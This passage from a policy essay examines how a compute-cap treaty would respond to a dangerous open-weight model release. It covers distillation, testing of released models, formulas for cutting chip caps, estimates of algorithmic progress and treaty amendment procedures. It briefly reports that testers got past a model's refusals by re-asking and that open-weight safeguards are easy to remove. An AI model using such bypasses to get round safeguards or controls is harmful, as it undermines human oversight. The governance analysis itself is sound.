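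OpenAI concluded that publication might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier, partly because another open-weight model already performed at or near the same level. This reasoning would not apply to a model released in breach of a pause, because if the pause had been working, no comparable model would be available to download.

Removing safeguards from models trained to refuse harmful requests is often easy too, according to UK AISI. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, UK AISI's testers got round the refusal by asking again a few times. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An authority should therefore ignore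 refusals when it decides whether a released model exceeds the threshold.

Users can also get more from a model without changing its weights by letting it work for longer. Lyptus Research measured models' cyber ability by how long the tasks they can handle would take a person. GPT-5.3-Codex handled 3.1-hour tasks when it could process two million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, and 10.5-hour tasks when it could process ten million, The Decoder reports. Because the same weights can produce such different results, a permitted threshold would have to state how much inference testers should allow.

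### Distillation

Capability can also spread without a leak. In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate them. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than the original LLaMA model, and the project cost less than $600.

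*AI breakout time* says distillation lets competitors get within one or two generations of the frontier quickly and cheaply, and claims that Chinese companies have relied heavily on it. The paper gives this as one reason to destroy the weights of the strongest closed models, since competitors can learn from those models too.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may not transfer all of the original model's capabilities. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rivals the best American models in some areas but is much worse at building cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse most requests for attacks, leaving few examples to copy.

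The proposed rule would usually miss distillation. If every closed model stayed within the permitted threshold, most models distilled from them would too, but the public's starting point would still gradually rise. The authority would need to track the best open-weight model continually, because there might be no single release large enough to attract attention.

After an unauthorised release, anyone could use the prohibited model to train others, with no company watching for suspicious customers. Deleting every copy of the original would not remove the models trained with it, and some of those might be small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

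### Testing a released model

The authority would first have to identify the released model. If it had leaked from a company, that company could compare the public files with its originals, although it might prefer not to admit the leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to a public website. People spent several days guessing where it came from before the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. If nobody claims a model, testers can still run it, but they will know little about how it was trained.

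They could roughly estimate the training compute with a common rule of thumb, which is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 10^11 parameters trained on 10^13 tokens would have taken about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The files show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens, and the calculation leaves out most of what distillation and later post-training contribute. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using compute at most as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely. The decision would have to rest on what the model can do.

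Governments have already measured a new model's capabilities within a week of its release. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

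In a week, the institutes produced a useful but partial assessment of K3's ability to assist cyberattacks. Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited the tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. They did not report on biology or automated AI research, the dangers that matter most to the breakout proposal.

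K3 also completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. If the limit on permitted capability had been the ability to finish that attack, K3 would have exceeded it under a rule that counted the best attempt, but not under one that counted the average. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts can also be cheap, since UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt by GLM-5.2 cost about $46. But one success in ten is thin evidence, as it is statistically compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%.

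A general score has a similar problem. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, at 151.6 on its index, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. If the threshold were 155, nobody could be confident which side K2.6 was on. Testers can compare two models more reliably than they can place one on an absolute scale, because some errors affect both models alike. That is a reason to define the threshold by a named reference model and run that model on the same tests as the released one.

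The authority would then need to allow for improvements that users might make later. To estimate their effect, it could remove the model's refusals, give it tools and plenty of inference compute, and spend a few weeks on post-training aimed at the dangerous abilities. The result would still be a lower bound on what the model could do, because thousands of people would keep experimenting after the official testers had stopped. The authority would have to judge how much margin to add, and a larger margin would require a lower cap.

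### Two ways to be wrong

Testers underestimate a model when they mistake refusal for inability, stop too early or leave out a dangerous subject. UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. If the authority underestimated a prohibited model, it would leave the cap too high and go on believing that violators were years away from building a dangerous model. It might not discover the mistake until a violator had built one.

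False alarms are more likely when the authority relies on early claims or a single impressive score. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* reported in its headline that the open-weight model had matched Anthropic's restricted one at finding bugs. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks overall and well behind the strongest closed American models. Both findings could be right, because finding a flaw is easier than building an attack that exploits it. Z.ai's own figures show the same gap for GLM-5.3, which narrowly beat Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247 in a six-hour test of building attacks.

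If an authority cut the cap because of the first kind of score, it might force organisations to give up chips for no benefit. After one or two such mistakes, organisations would have good reason to resist the next order, even if it was justified. Somebody could also cause a false alarm deliberately, by training a mediocre model to excel at the authority's tests and publishing it to make rivals give up hardware.

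A false alarm is easier to correct than an underestimate. After a false alarm, the authority could return chips it had kept in storage, though it could not make up for the lost work. After an underestimate, violators would keep whatever progress they had made. This favours acting on incomplete evidence, provided that the first step is temporary. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, takes a similar approach. A developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities stops certain work, other developers then stop too, and the investigation takes place while they wait. An authority could likewise freeze the use of some chips as soon as preliminary tests suggested a breach, and order a lasting cut only once fuller tests had confirmed it.

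## How far a cap would have to fall

Once tests confirm that a released model exceeds the permitted threshold, the authority has to decide how many chips a "correspondingly" lower cap would allow. A simple formula illustrates the calculation, but it does not come from *AI breakout time* or any of the treaty drafts.

### A formula for the cap

Let R be the training compute, in FLOP, that a violator would still need to get from the best available model to a dangerous one, using the methods known when the authority set the cap. Let e be the efficiency gain since then, so that e = 3 means better methods have cut the requirement to a third. C is the number of chips the violator holds, and F is the number of useful operations each chip does per second. The breakout time is then

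T = R / (e × C × F)

and the highest cap that keeps T at its target is

C = R / (e × T × F).

The cap has to halve if a release removes half the remaining work or if methods become twice as efficient.

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 works in 8-bit arithmetic at half its theoretical speed, which gives an F of about 10^15. They describe this assumption as realistic but optimistic. At that speed, 16 H100s need about a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP and about two years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The examples in earlier sections used an F of 4 × 10^14, at which the same runs would take two and a half times as long.

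Suppose R is 10^24 FLOP, the target is two years and the cap is 16 chips. Somebody then publishes a model that leaves only 10^23 FLOP to do. A violator with 16 chips would need about 73 days. To restore the two years, the authority would have to lower the cap to 1.6 chips, which by MIRI's figures is the capacity of 5 to 16 good home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that their limit of 16 might have to come down and mention 8, but in this example 8 chips would finish the work in under five months.

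Their agreement limits an unmonitored cluster to 16 chips. A cap on all the chips a company holds would presumably be much higher, but it would have to fall by the same proportion. If R were 10^27 FLOP, the two-year cap would be about 16,000 chips, and a release that removed nine-tenths of the work would lower it to about 1,600.

### Where the 16 chips come from

In this example, 16 chips need two years to reach the size of run that MIRI would prohibit. MIRI does not claim that a run of that size would produce a dangerous model, and *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI hopes it would not.

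A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars and is slightly smaller than the runs used to train models near the frontier in 2025. MIRI did not think those models were dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the ceiling below the compute used to train them partly because it expected methods to improve in the one or two years before any agreement took effect, and partly to allow for what it did not know.

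By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each. Scher and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop people from using the ones with public weights, but feasible to stop them from changing those models much, so they proposed the separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. The released model in the example still needs exactly that much post-training, so somebody could legally do all of it with the inspectors' approval.

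The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. Above it, inspectors would check that developers used only methods from an approved list. An undeclared cluster at the 16-chip limit would need two years to reach the upper threshold, and MIRI thinks somebody might notice it in that time. A smaller limit would affect more private owners, and MIRI concedes that even 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

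MIRI describes the result as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that existed before the agreement, and that 10^22 FLOP is not enough even with methods developed illegally afterwards.

One reader of the agreement thought 16 chips was too strict. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to repeat one. Because no such run had caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it was enough if a small cluster would need about 50 years to repeat one, after allowing for a tenfold improvement in methods, which gave a limit of about 64 chips. MIRI replied that the difference between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP explained most of the disagreement, and that 8-bit arithmetic would double the speed the reader had assumed. With that correction, the reader's calculation gives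 a limit of about 32 chips.

So the reader's starting cap and MIRI's differ by only a factor of two, because the reader allowed for 50 times as much remaining work but wanted 25 times as much delay, and these differences nearly cancel. People who roughly agree on a starting cap for such different reasons would probably disagree again after a release, when somebody had to say how much of the work remained.

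### How fast methods improve

The cap would have to fall even if nobody released anything, because e grows. In language model pre-training, it tripled each year between 2012 and 2023, according to a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. At that rate, a 16-chip cap would have to fall to 5.3 chips after one year and 1.8 after two. Two years of ordinary progress would require almost as large a cut as the release in the example. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the search for hidden chips is the first control to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls.

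Two estimates from December 2025 put the gain higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They then used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Within each generation, Meta applied the same methods and data to models of different sizes, so the differences in capability show the effect of extra compute alone.

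On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of about 2.7. The best models in the industry also improved by 0.297 points a year beyond the gains from added compute. To get the same improvement from compute alone, developers would have had to multiply it by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. For the models that made the best use of their compute, Ho and colleagues got a factor of 9.

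The uncertainty is very large, mainly because the three generations of LLaMA give different estimates. LLaMA 2 alone implies a 4-fold gain per year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. With statistical error included, their range for the central estimate runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold per year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. Its author, Aaron Scher, chose a series of scores on a widely used index and found the least compute that anyone had needed to reach each score at successive dates between 2023 and 2025. He then measured how fast this minimum fell. The median across the scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. The estimates for individual scores range from 2 to about 30,000, and some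 rest on only two or three models. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability level that somebody has already reached. These developers can distil the earlier model or use it to generate training data, and they know that the goal is achievable. Ho and colleagues tried to isolate improvements in the methods themselves, so they left out distilled models. Both teams captured some of the recent gains from post-training, which the 2024 paper excluded.

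Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, criticised Scher's estimate in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He first suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figure. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method was too sensitive to small choices. He added that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that newer models often think for longer before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. But he agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress. His forecast for one particular score implied that the compute needed to reach it would fall thirteenfold over the next year, which Scher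 also considered quite likely.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this evidence, calls it shoddy, and gives a personal best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The table applies four of the estimates to a 16-chip cap. The ranges are not strictly comparable because the teams calculated them in different ways.

| Estimate | Annual gain | Range | Cap after one year | Cap after two years |
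|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, pre-training only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 5.3 chips | 1.8 chips |
| Ho and colleagues, best models | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.7 chips | 0.4 chips |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.6 chips | 0.2 chips |
| MIRI, expected catch-up | 20 | 2 to 200 | 0.8 chips | 0.04 chips |

The lower estimates are probably the better guide for a breakout, because a violator trying to build something more dangerous than any existing model has no such model to catch up with or distil. The catch-up rate matters more for a training threshold, since it describes how soon a small run could reproduce an existing model. It would also matter for a breakout if a government had secretly built the dangerous model and its outputs leaked.

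A pause that restricted research should slow these trends, though nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI thinks better training data accounts for much of the measured progress, and a ban on new algorithms alone might leave companies free to keep improving their data. MIRI's definition of restricted methods does include selecting and generating data.

Some efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and others, described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at larger sizes, a violator confined to small runs would gain less than the average from modern methods. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the runs a pause would prohibit are about a million times larger.

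### Research that speeds up, and chips that don't help

The formula holds e fixed once a violator has started work, but the violator could keep improving its methods during the project. If they improved threefold each year, a project expected to take two years on 16 chips would take just under 13 months, and the cap would have to be about 4.4 chips to make it last two years. On its own, a small team working in secret would be unlikely to improve its methods as fast as a whole industry, but it might come closer if it could use a released model that was good at AI research.

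At the extreme, AI could recursively improve itself through better methods alone, without new chips, in a loop known as a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such an explosion is possible, hardware constraints would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. That would be a serious problem for any rule based on chips. The number of chips could still matter, though, because the AIs doing the research would have to run on them.

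Whether such an explosion could happen depends on how much progress each extra unit of research produces. The loop accelerates if doubling all the research done so far would more than double efficiency, and dies down if efficiency would less than double. Epoch AI reports estimates on both sides of this threshold. Correcting them for faster past progress makes an explosion look more likely, but accounting for how much of that progress came from larger training runs, which the estimates ignore, makes it look less likely. The report's author leans towards thinking that compute shortages would prevent the most extreme acceleration.

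Some historical evidence supports this view. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes how a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran small tests of its own. The team found that the most important advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, so researchers couldn't simply discover them on a small model and then scale them up. If future advances are similar, a lower cap would slow the growth of e as well as the training itself, and it would gain more time than the formula gives.

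The formula also assumes that twice as many chips do the work in half the time. Research rarely scales that well, because teams run their most promising experiments first and the same few people have to interpret all the results. Suppose instead that breakout time varies with the inverse square root of the number of chips, so that a team needs four times as many chips to finish in half the time. Limiting chips is then a weaker means of control. If a release halves R, the authority has to cut the cap to a quarter. If the release removes nine-tenths of the work, the cap has to fall by a factor of 100, from 16 chips to 0.16, or from 16,000 to 160. A violator who secretly doubled its chips would also gain less, since its breakout time would fall by 29% rather than 50%.

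Some steps take the same time however many chips a team has. The team must plan the project, gather data and recruit people, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Suppose a two-year breakout consists of six months of such steps and 18 months of computing. A release that removes nine-tenths of the computing leaves 1.8 months of it, so the breakout takes 7.8 months. If the six months of other steps remain, a tenfold cut in the cap still restores the two years. But the publisher of the weights may have done much of the planning and data collection too. If the release removes all six months, the authority has to stretch 1.8 months of computing to 24, which means lowering the cap from 16 chips to 1.2.

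Fixed steps can also make a cut unnecessary. If those steps alone would still take two years after the release, the breakout time has not fallen below its target, but an authority that counted only FLOP would order a cut anyway.

### Running the released model

So far C has stood for chips used in training, but the formula doesn't account for the same chips being able to run the released model. Unlike a training threshold, a cap limits this use too, though how much depends heavily on memory.

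A hypothetical model with 10^12 parameters, stored at one byte each, has 1,000 gigabytes of weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights need 13 chips, and someone with 16 chips has about 280 gigabytes left. One set of weights can serve many sessions at once, each working on its own task, but every session needs memory for the text it has processed. If that takes one gigabyte per session, 16 chips can run about 280 sessions.

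These sessions would use only a small part of the chips' arithmetic capacity, so the holder would run out of memory long before reaching that limit. Large models often use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and each parameter used takes about two FLOP. If the model uses 5 × 10^10 parameters per token, each token takes 10^11 FLOP. At 40 tokens a second each, the 280 sessions together need about 10^15 FLOP a second, or 7% of the 1.6 × 10^16 available under the earlier assumption.

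The usual unit for a cap leaves out memory. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by speed alone. They think memory is important but matters less than speed, which is reasonable for a rule aimed at training. NVIDIA's H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory, at 141 gigabytes. Sixteen H200s count as 16 H100-equivalents, but on the same assumptions they could run more than 1,200 sessions, over four times as many as 16 H100s. A cap meant to limit the use of a released model would have to count memory as well.

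At 8 H100s, the full weights no longer fit in the chips' memory. The holder could compress them to half a byte per parameter, losing some quality, and still run about 140 sessions. At 1.6 H100s, even the compressed version would not fit. The holder could keep most of it in a computer's ordinary memory and run it very slowly, or switch to a smaller model. So a severe cut to a small holder's cap can limit use more than the formula implies, but only while the model remains too large for the hardware.

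On the same assumptions, a big company with 100,000 H100s could still run 175,000 sessions after a tenfold cut, down from 1.75 million. If the released model were good at AI research, this might be a larger research staff than any company has ever employed. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running, which made it easier to let inference continue. A released model above the permitted threshold could change that.

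A cap would not prevent harm that takes very little inference. For example, someone who wants help making a biological weapon may need only one session with the model.

### The number nobody knows

All the calculations depend on R, which MIRI says nobody knows. Developers can often predict how well a larger model will guess the next word in a text, but they find it much harder to predict which dangerous abilities a given improvement will bring. These predictions also assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI thinks the predictions might become useful if a pause actually stopped progress in both.

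Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older attempt to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, uses a method that gives an upper bound. Epoch AI therefore shifts the results towards lower values to get closer to a central estimate. An authority that wants violators to be at least two years away needs a lower bound instead, because the danger is that R is smaller than expected. If R could be anywhere from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, the two-year cap could be anywhere from 1.6 to about 16,000 chips.

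The proportion by which an authority should reduce its existing cap also depends on R, so it can't avoid the problem by considering only the proportion. Even if everybody agrees that a released model saves a violator 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training, the right cut depends on how much training the violator would have needed without the model.

| Work remaining before the release (FLOP) | Work remaining after it (FLOP) | Cut needed in the cap |
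|---|---|---|
| 9.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 99% |
| 10^24 | 10^23 | 90% |
| 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^24 | 9% |
| 10^26 | 9.91 × 10^25 | 1% |

The same release could therefore justify taking almost every chip or hardly any. Testing the released model more thoroughly would not settle how many to take, because the missing information is about a dangerous model that does not exist yet.

The saving is uncertain too. Officials could try to infer it from test scores, using the relation between compute and capability that Ho and colleagues estimated. On their scale, GPT-5 scored 0.37 points above o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Matching that gap through compute alone would take about 6 to 22 times as much compute, depending on which generation of LLaMA is used to convert points into compute. An authority that compared a released model with the best permitted one in this way would face a similar range of uncertainty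 before it began to estimate R.

The formula is still useful for ruling things out. If a release removes a large share of the remaining work, cutting the cap by 5 or 10% cannot restore the breakout time. And if the required cap comes out at a fraction of one chip, officials would know that limits on hardware alone could not restore it. But the formula cannot justify ordering a company to give up, say, 37% of its chips, because a company that disagreed could choose another plausible R and arrive at 5%. A treaty could instead fix the size of the cut in advance, for instance by halving the cap whenever a released model beat a named reference model by an agreed margin. Nobody could show that half was the right amount, but every chip holder would know how far the cap would fall after such a release.

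## Who may lower a cap, and how fast

Even if a treaty fixed the size of a cut in advance, someone would have to declare that a release had triggered it. *AI breakout time* mentions only an unspecified authority, but Scher and colleagues set out a detailed procedure in their agreement. They offer the text as an illustration and warn that they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, so negotiators would still have to settle several points.

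### The thirty-day power

Under Article III, the executive council of the United States and China can veto the technical body's changes to the limits. The council also appoints that body's Director-General for four years and can dismiss them early. When waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a limit immediately without asking either country. This power covers the FLOP thresholds for training, the largest cluster that may operate outside monitored facilities, and the boundaries of restricted research.

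An emergency change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it by consensus. A country that wanted the old limit back could therefore get it without casting a veto, by asking for more tests until the thirty days ran out.

The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same order again. If so, the thirty-day limit would have little effect. If not, the Director-General might be unable to act even if new tests showed the model was more dangerous than anyone had thought. It is also unclear whether a country could use its general veto over the technical body to cancel an emergency change on the second day.

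Because the agreement has no per-entity compute cap, governments would need to write one into the treaty from the start, with a power to lower it, or add one during the crisis. Article XIV separates amendments to the main text from technical changes, which the technical body can make unless they are vetoed. The council must send a proposed amendment to all member states with an explanation, but only council members vote on it. An amendment therefore needs the same two votes as an extension of an emergency change. But the Director-General cannot impose an amendment provisionally, so the authority would lose its quick first step.

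### A release, day by day

Suppose the treaty did include a cap that the Director-General could lower, and somebody published a prohibited model on day 0.

If the model came from a company in a member state, another member could complain under Article XI. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could require the state to give up AI hardware. This resembles the breakout essay's rule, but it takes chips only from the offender. It also needs consensus, and the draft doesn't require an accused council member to stand aside.

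Meanwhile, the technical body would test the model. Article XIII lets it test models that developers have trained openly within the limits, and use the results to decide whether the limits should change. That wording doesn't cover a prohibited model, but this hardly matters once the technical body can download the weights. A bigger problem is that thorough testers might want to post-train the model with more than 10^23 FLOP, which the agreement forbids. The technical body could grant an exemption for safety evaluations, but either council member could veto it.

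The British and American institutes took a week to produce their partial results on Kimi K3. If the technical body worked equally fast, the Director-General could lower the cap on day 7. Moving the chips would take longer. States have 120 days after the agreement comes into force to bring their large clusters into monitored facilities. The draft sets no deadline for clusters that come under the rules later because a limit has fallen. If the same 120 days applied, the emergency order would lapse three months before anyone had to comply with it. Ordinary chip transfers also need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, although the draft allows faster transfers in emergencies.

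On day 37 the order lapses unless both countries have agreed to keep it. In the previous section's example, a violator with 16 chips needed about 73 days, and a cap of 1.6 chips restored the two-year breakout time. Suppose the violator works at full speed for the first seven days, drops to a tenth of that speed while the order lasts, and then gets all 16 chips back. It finishes on day 100, so the emergency cut delays it by 27 days. If both countries had confirmed the cut and the violator had kept to the lower cap, it would have finished on about day 667.

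One country's refusal can therefore undo almost all of the delay, because a chip cap stays low only if both countries agree. Either country can keep training restricted on its own, however, because Article IV requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in writing. If China let the emergency order lapse, American inspectors could still turn down every such run, including post-training of the released model. Chinese inspectors could do the same if Washington blocked the extension.

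This safeguard doesn't cover inference or training runs below 10^22 FLOP. For larger runs, the commentary on Article IV contradicts the article by describing a duty to report but not to get approval, so negotiators would have to decide which rule they wanted.

### Laws with movable limits

Several existing laws let officials or governments change a technical number without renegotiating the rest of the text. The four in the table differ considerably in who can make the change and how long it takes.

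| Law | Who decides | By what vote | How quickly | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | All member states | Two-thirds if consensus fails, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | Six months' notice before the meeting, then normally six months before the change takes effect | Several times since 1990 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical changes to its annexes | All member states, after its Executive Council makes a recommendation | A recommended change passes if no state objects within 90 days; otherwise a conference decides, by two-thirds if consensus fails | Normally 180 days after approval | Yes, including for nerve agents in 2019 |
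| EU AI Act, compute threshold | European Commission | Majority of commissioners, but the Parliament or the Council of member states can block the change | Three months for objections, which either body can extend by three | Threshold still at its original level in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, definition of a frontier model | Legislature and governor, after advice from the Department of Technology | Majority of each house | Usually the January after the bill passes | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |

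The Montreal Protocol has the best record. The original 1987 treaty required rich countries to halve their production and use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete phase-out by 1996. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. But members can adjust limits only for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add hydrofluorocarbons, they needed an amendment, which they agreed in October 2016. It came into force in January 2019 and binds only the countries that ratify it. A compute cap left out of the original treaty might meet the same delay if adding it required ratification.

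The Montreal procedure normally takes about a year from proposal to effect. That would suit a cap that falls gradually as training methods improve, but it would be far too slow after a release. By the time the lower cap took effect, the year of warning called for in the breakout essay would be over.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for technical changes, but it is no faster. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding such agents to the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. Member states approved additions in November 2019, and these took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing language from this convention to make their own agreement more flexible. The distinction between technical changes and amendments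 may be worth copying, but with a faster timetable.

The nuclear test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force, draws a stricter line between the two kinds of change. According to the Federation of American Scientists, members could make certain technical changes through a simplified process but would need a formal amendment to change the rules for on-site inspections. States seem to have wanted more protection where a change would give outsiders greater access to their territory. They might reasonably want the same protection before anyone could order their companies to give up chips.

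Domestic law can be quicker. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, explains that the European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold is as capable as those above it and apply the same rules to it. This second power would be more useful after an unexpected release, because the Commission could act on what the model can do without first setting a new threshold for all models. But developers of models covered by these rules only have to test and secure them and report serious incidents. They don't have to give up any hardware, which probably made it easier for legislators to leave the decision to officials.

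The United States briefly gave one official a similar power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI let the Secretary of Commerce update its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. In California, a 2024 bill would have let a state agency change the thresholds, but the governor vetoed it. The law that California passed the following year leaves the decision to the legislature. An official with the power to lower the cap could act quickly, but that power would need firmer legal protection than an executive order provides.

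*The Role of Compute Thresholds* also describes the interim final rule, which American agencies can use when they need to act fast. The agency puts the rule into force first and invites public comments afterwards, and the rule normally stays in force while the agency considers them. Delay therefore favours whoever wants to keep the new rule, whereas under the MIRI agreement it favours whoever wants the old limit back, because an emergency change disappears unless the council acts.

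### Formula or discretion

A treaty could avoid some of the delay by setting a formula for the cut before anyone knows whose model will leak. The simplest kind adjusts the threshold for better training methods. For example, a treaty could set its training threshold at 10^24 FLOP "at 2025 efficiency", and the permitted number of actual operations would fall each year as methods improved. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* calls this effective compute and points out that there is no agreed way to calculate it. The result depends on the measure of performance used, and the calculation ignores changes in risk, such as better defences. The formula also would not respond to a release, because it tracks only training methods.

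A formula for lowering the cap after a release would need a trigger, such as a published model beating a named reference model by an agreed margin. *Coordinated Pausing* uses a similar trigger in its agreement among companies. Antitrust law is the biggest legal obstacle to that agreement, because competitors would be agreeing among themselves to hold back. If governments put the trigger into a treaty and then into their own laws, companies would be following a legal requirement and would have less reason to worry about antitrust claims.

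The main advantage of such a rule is speed. The Director-General would only have to confirm the test result, and the cap would fall by the agreed amount. Chip holders could plan for the cut, such as by arranging storage or deciding which work to stop first, and they would have no vote to lobby against. A council of two countries with large AI industries would have reasons to delay a cut, especially if one of them thought its own companies could make better use of the released model.

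But a fixed cut will often be the wrong size. In the previous section, the same release justified a cut of anywhere from 1% to 99%, depending on how much work remained before the release. Officials with discretion could consider new evidence about this, whereas a formula would apply an assumption made years earlier. Officials could also decide that a release was important even though the model narrowly missed the margin.

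A poorly designed formula could also cut the cap too often. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model. If both had exceeded the permitted threshold and each had halved the cap, organisations would have lost three-quarters of their permitted chips in two months, although the second model built on the first. The treaty could avoid this by measuring each release against the strongest model that had already caused a cut. That reference would have to stay fixed until the next cut. If it moved up with every release, someone could publish a series of models that each fell just short of the margin needed for a cut, and the models anyone could build on would become much stronger without the cap being lowered.

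Experts surveyed for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) were wary of both approaches. In autumn 2024, 166 of the 379 people invited rated statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds averaged 1.54, one of the highest scores in the survey. Respondents also agreed, with an average of 1.20, that thresholds suffer from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people start aiming at it. The statement that exceeding a risk threshold should automatically lead to a fixed decision, such as a ban on deployment, averaged 0.00, mainly because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable.

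Most respondents did not want governments or companies to set thresholds alone. Governments alone scored -0.42, companies alone -1.43, and the two together -0.03. Only a panel that also included academics, civil society and people affected by the risks had clear support, at 1.08. Respondents from companies slightly opposed using compute thresholds to choose which systems need closer scrutiny, at -0.17, while other respondents supported it, at 0.79.

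The survey covered AI thresholds in general and came two years before the breakout proposal, so it is weak evidence about who should order an emergency cut in chips. A broad panel would probably be too slow to order one. But it could choose the reference model, the margin and the size of the first cut in advance, and review them every year. The Director-General would then apply the rule, and the council would decide later whether a lasting cut should be larger or smaller. This would use a formula when speed matters most and allow judgement once the tests are better. It would also give other countries and outside experts some influence over a system that the MIRI draft leaves largely to two governments.

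### Different rules for tightening and loosening

In Scher and colleagues' agreement, the council needs consensus to relax a limit. They consider this a strength because it protects the limits from short-term political pressure. After a release, however, the same requirement protects the old cap, which may no longer be safe. That cap returns automatically unless both countries vote to keep the lower one.

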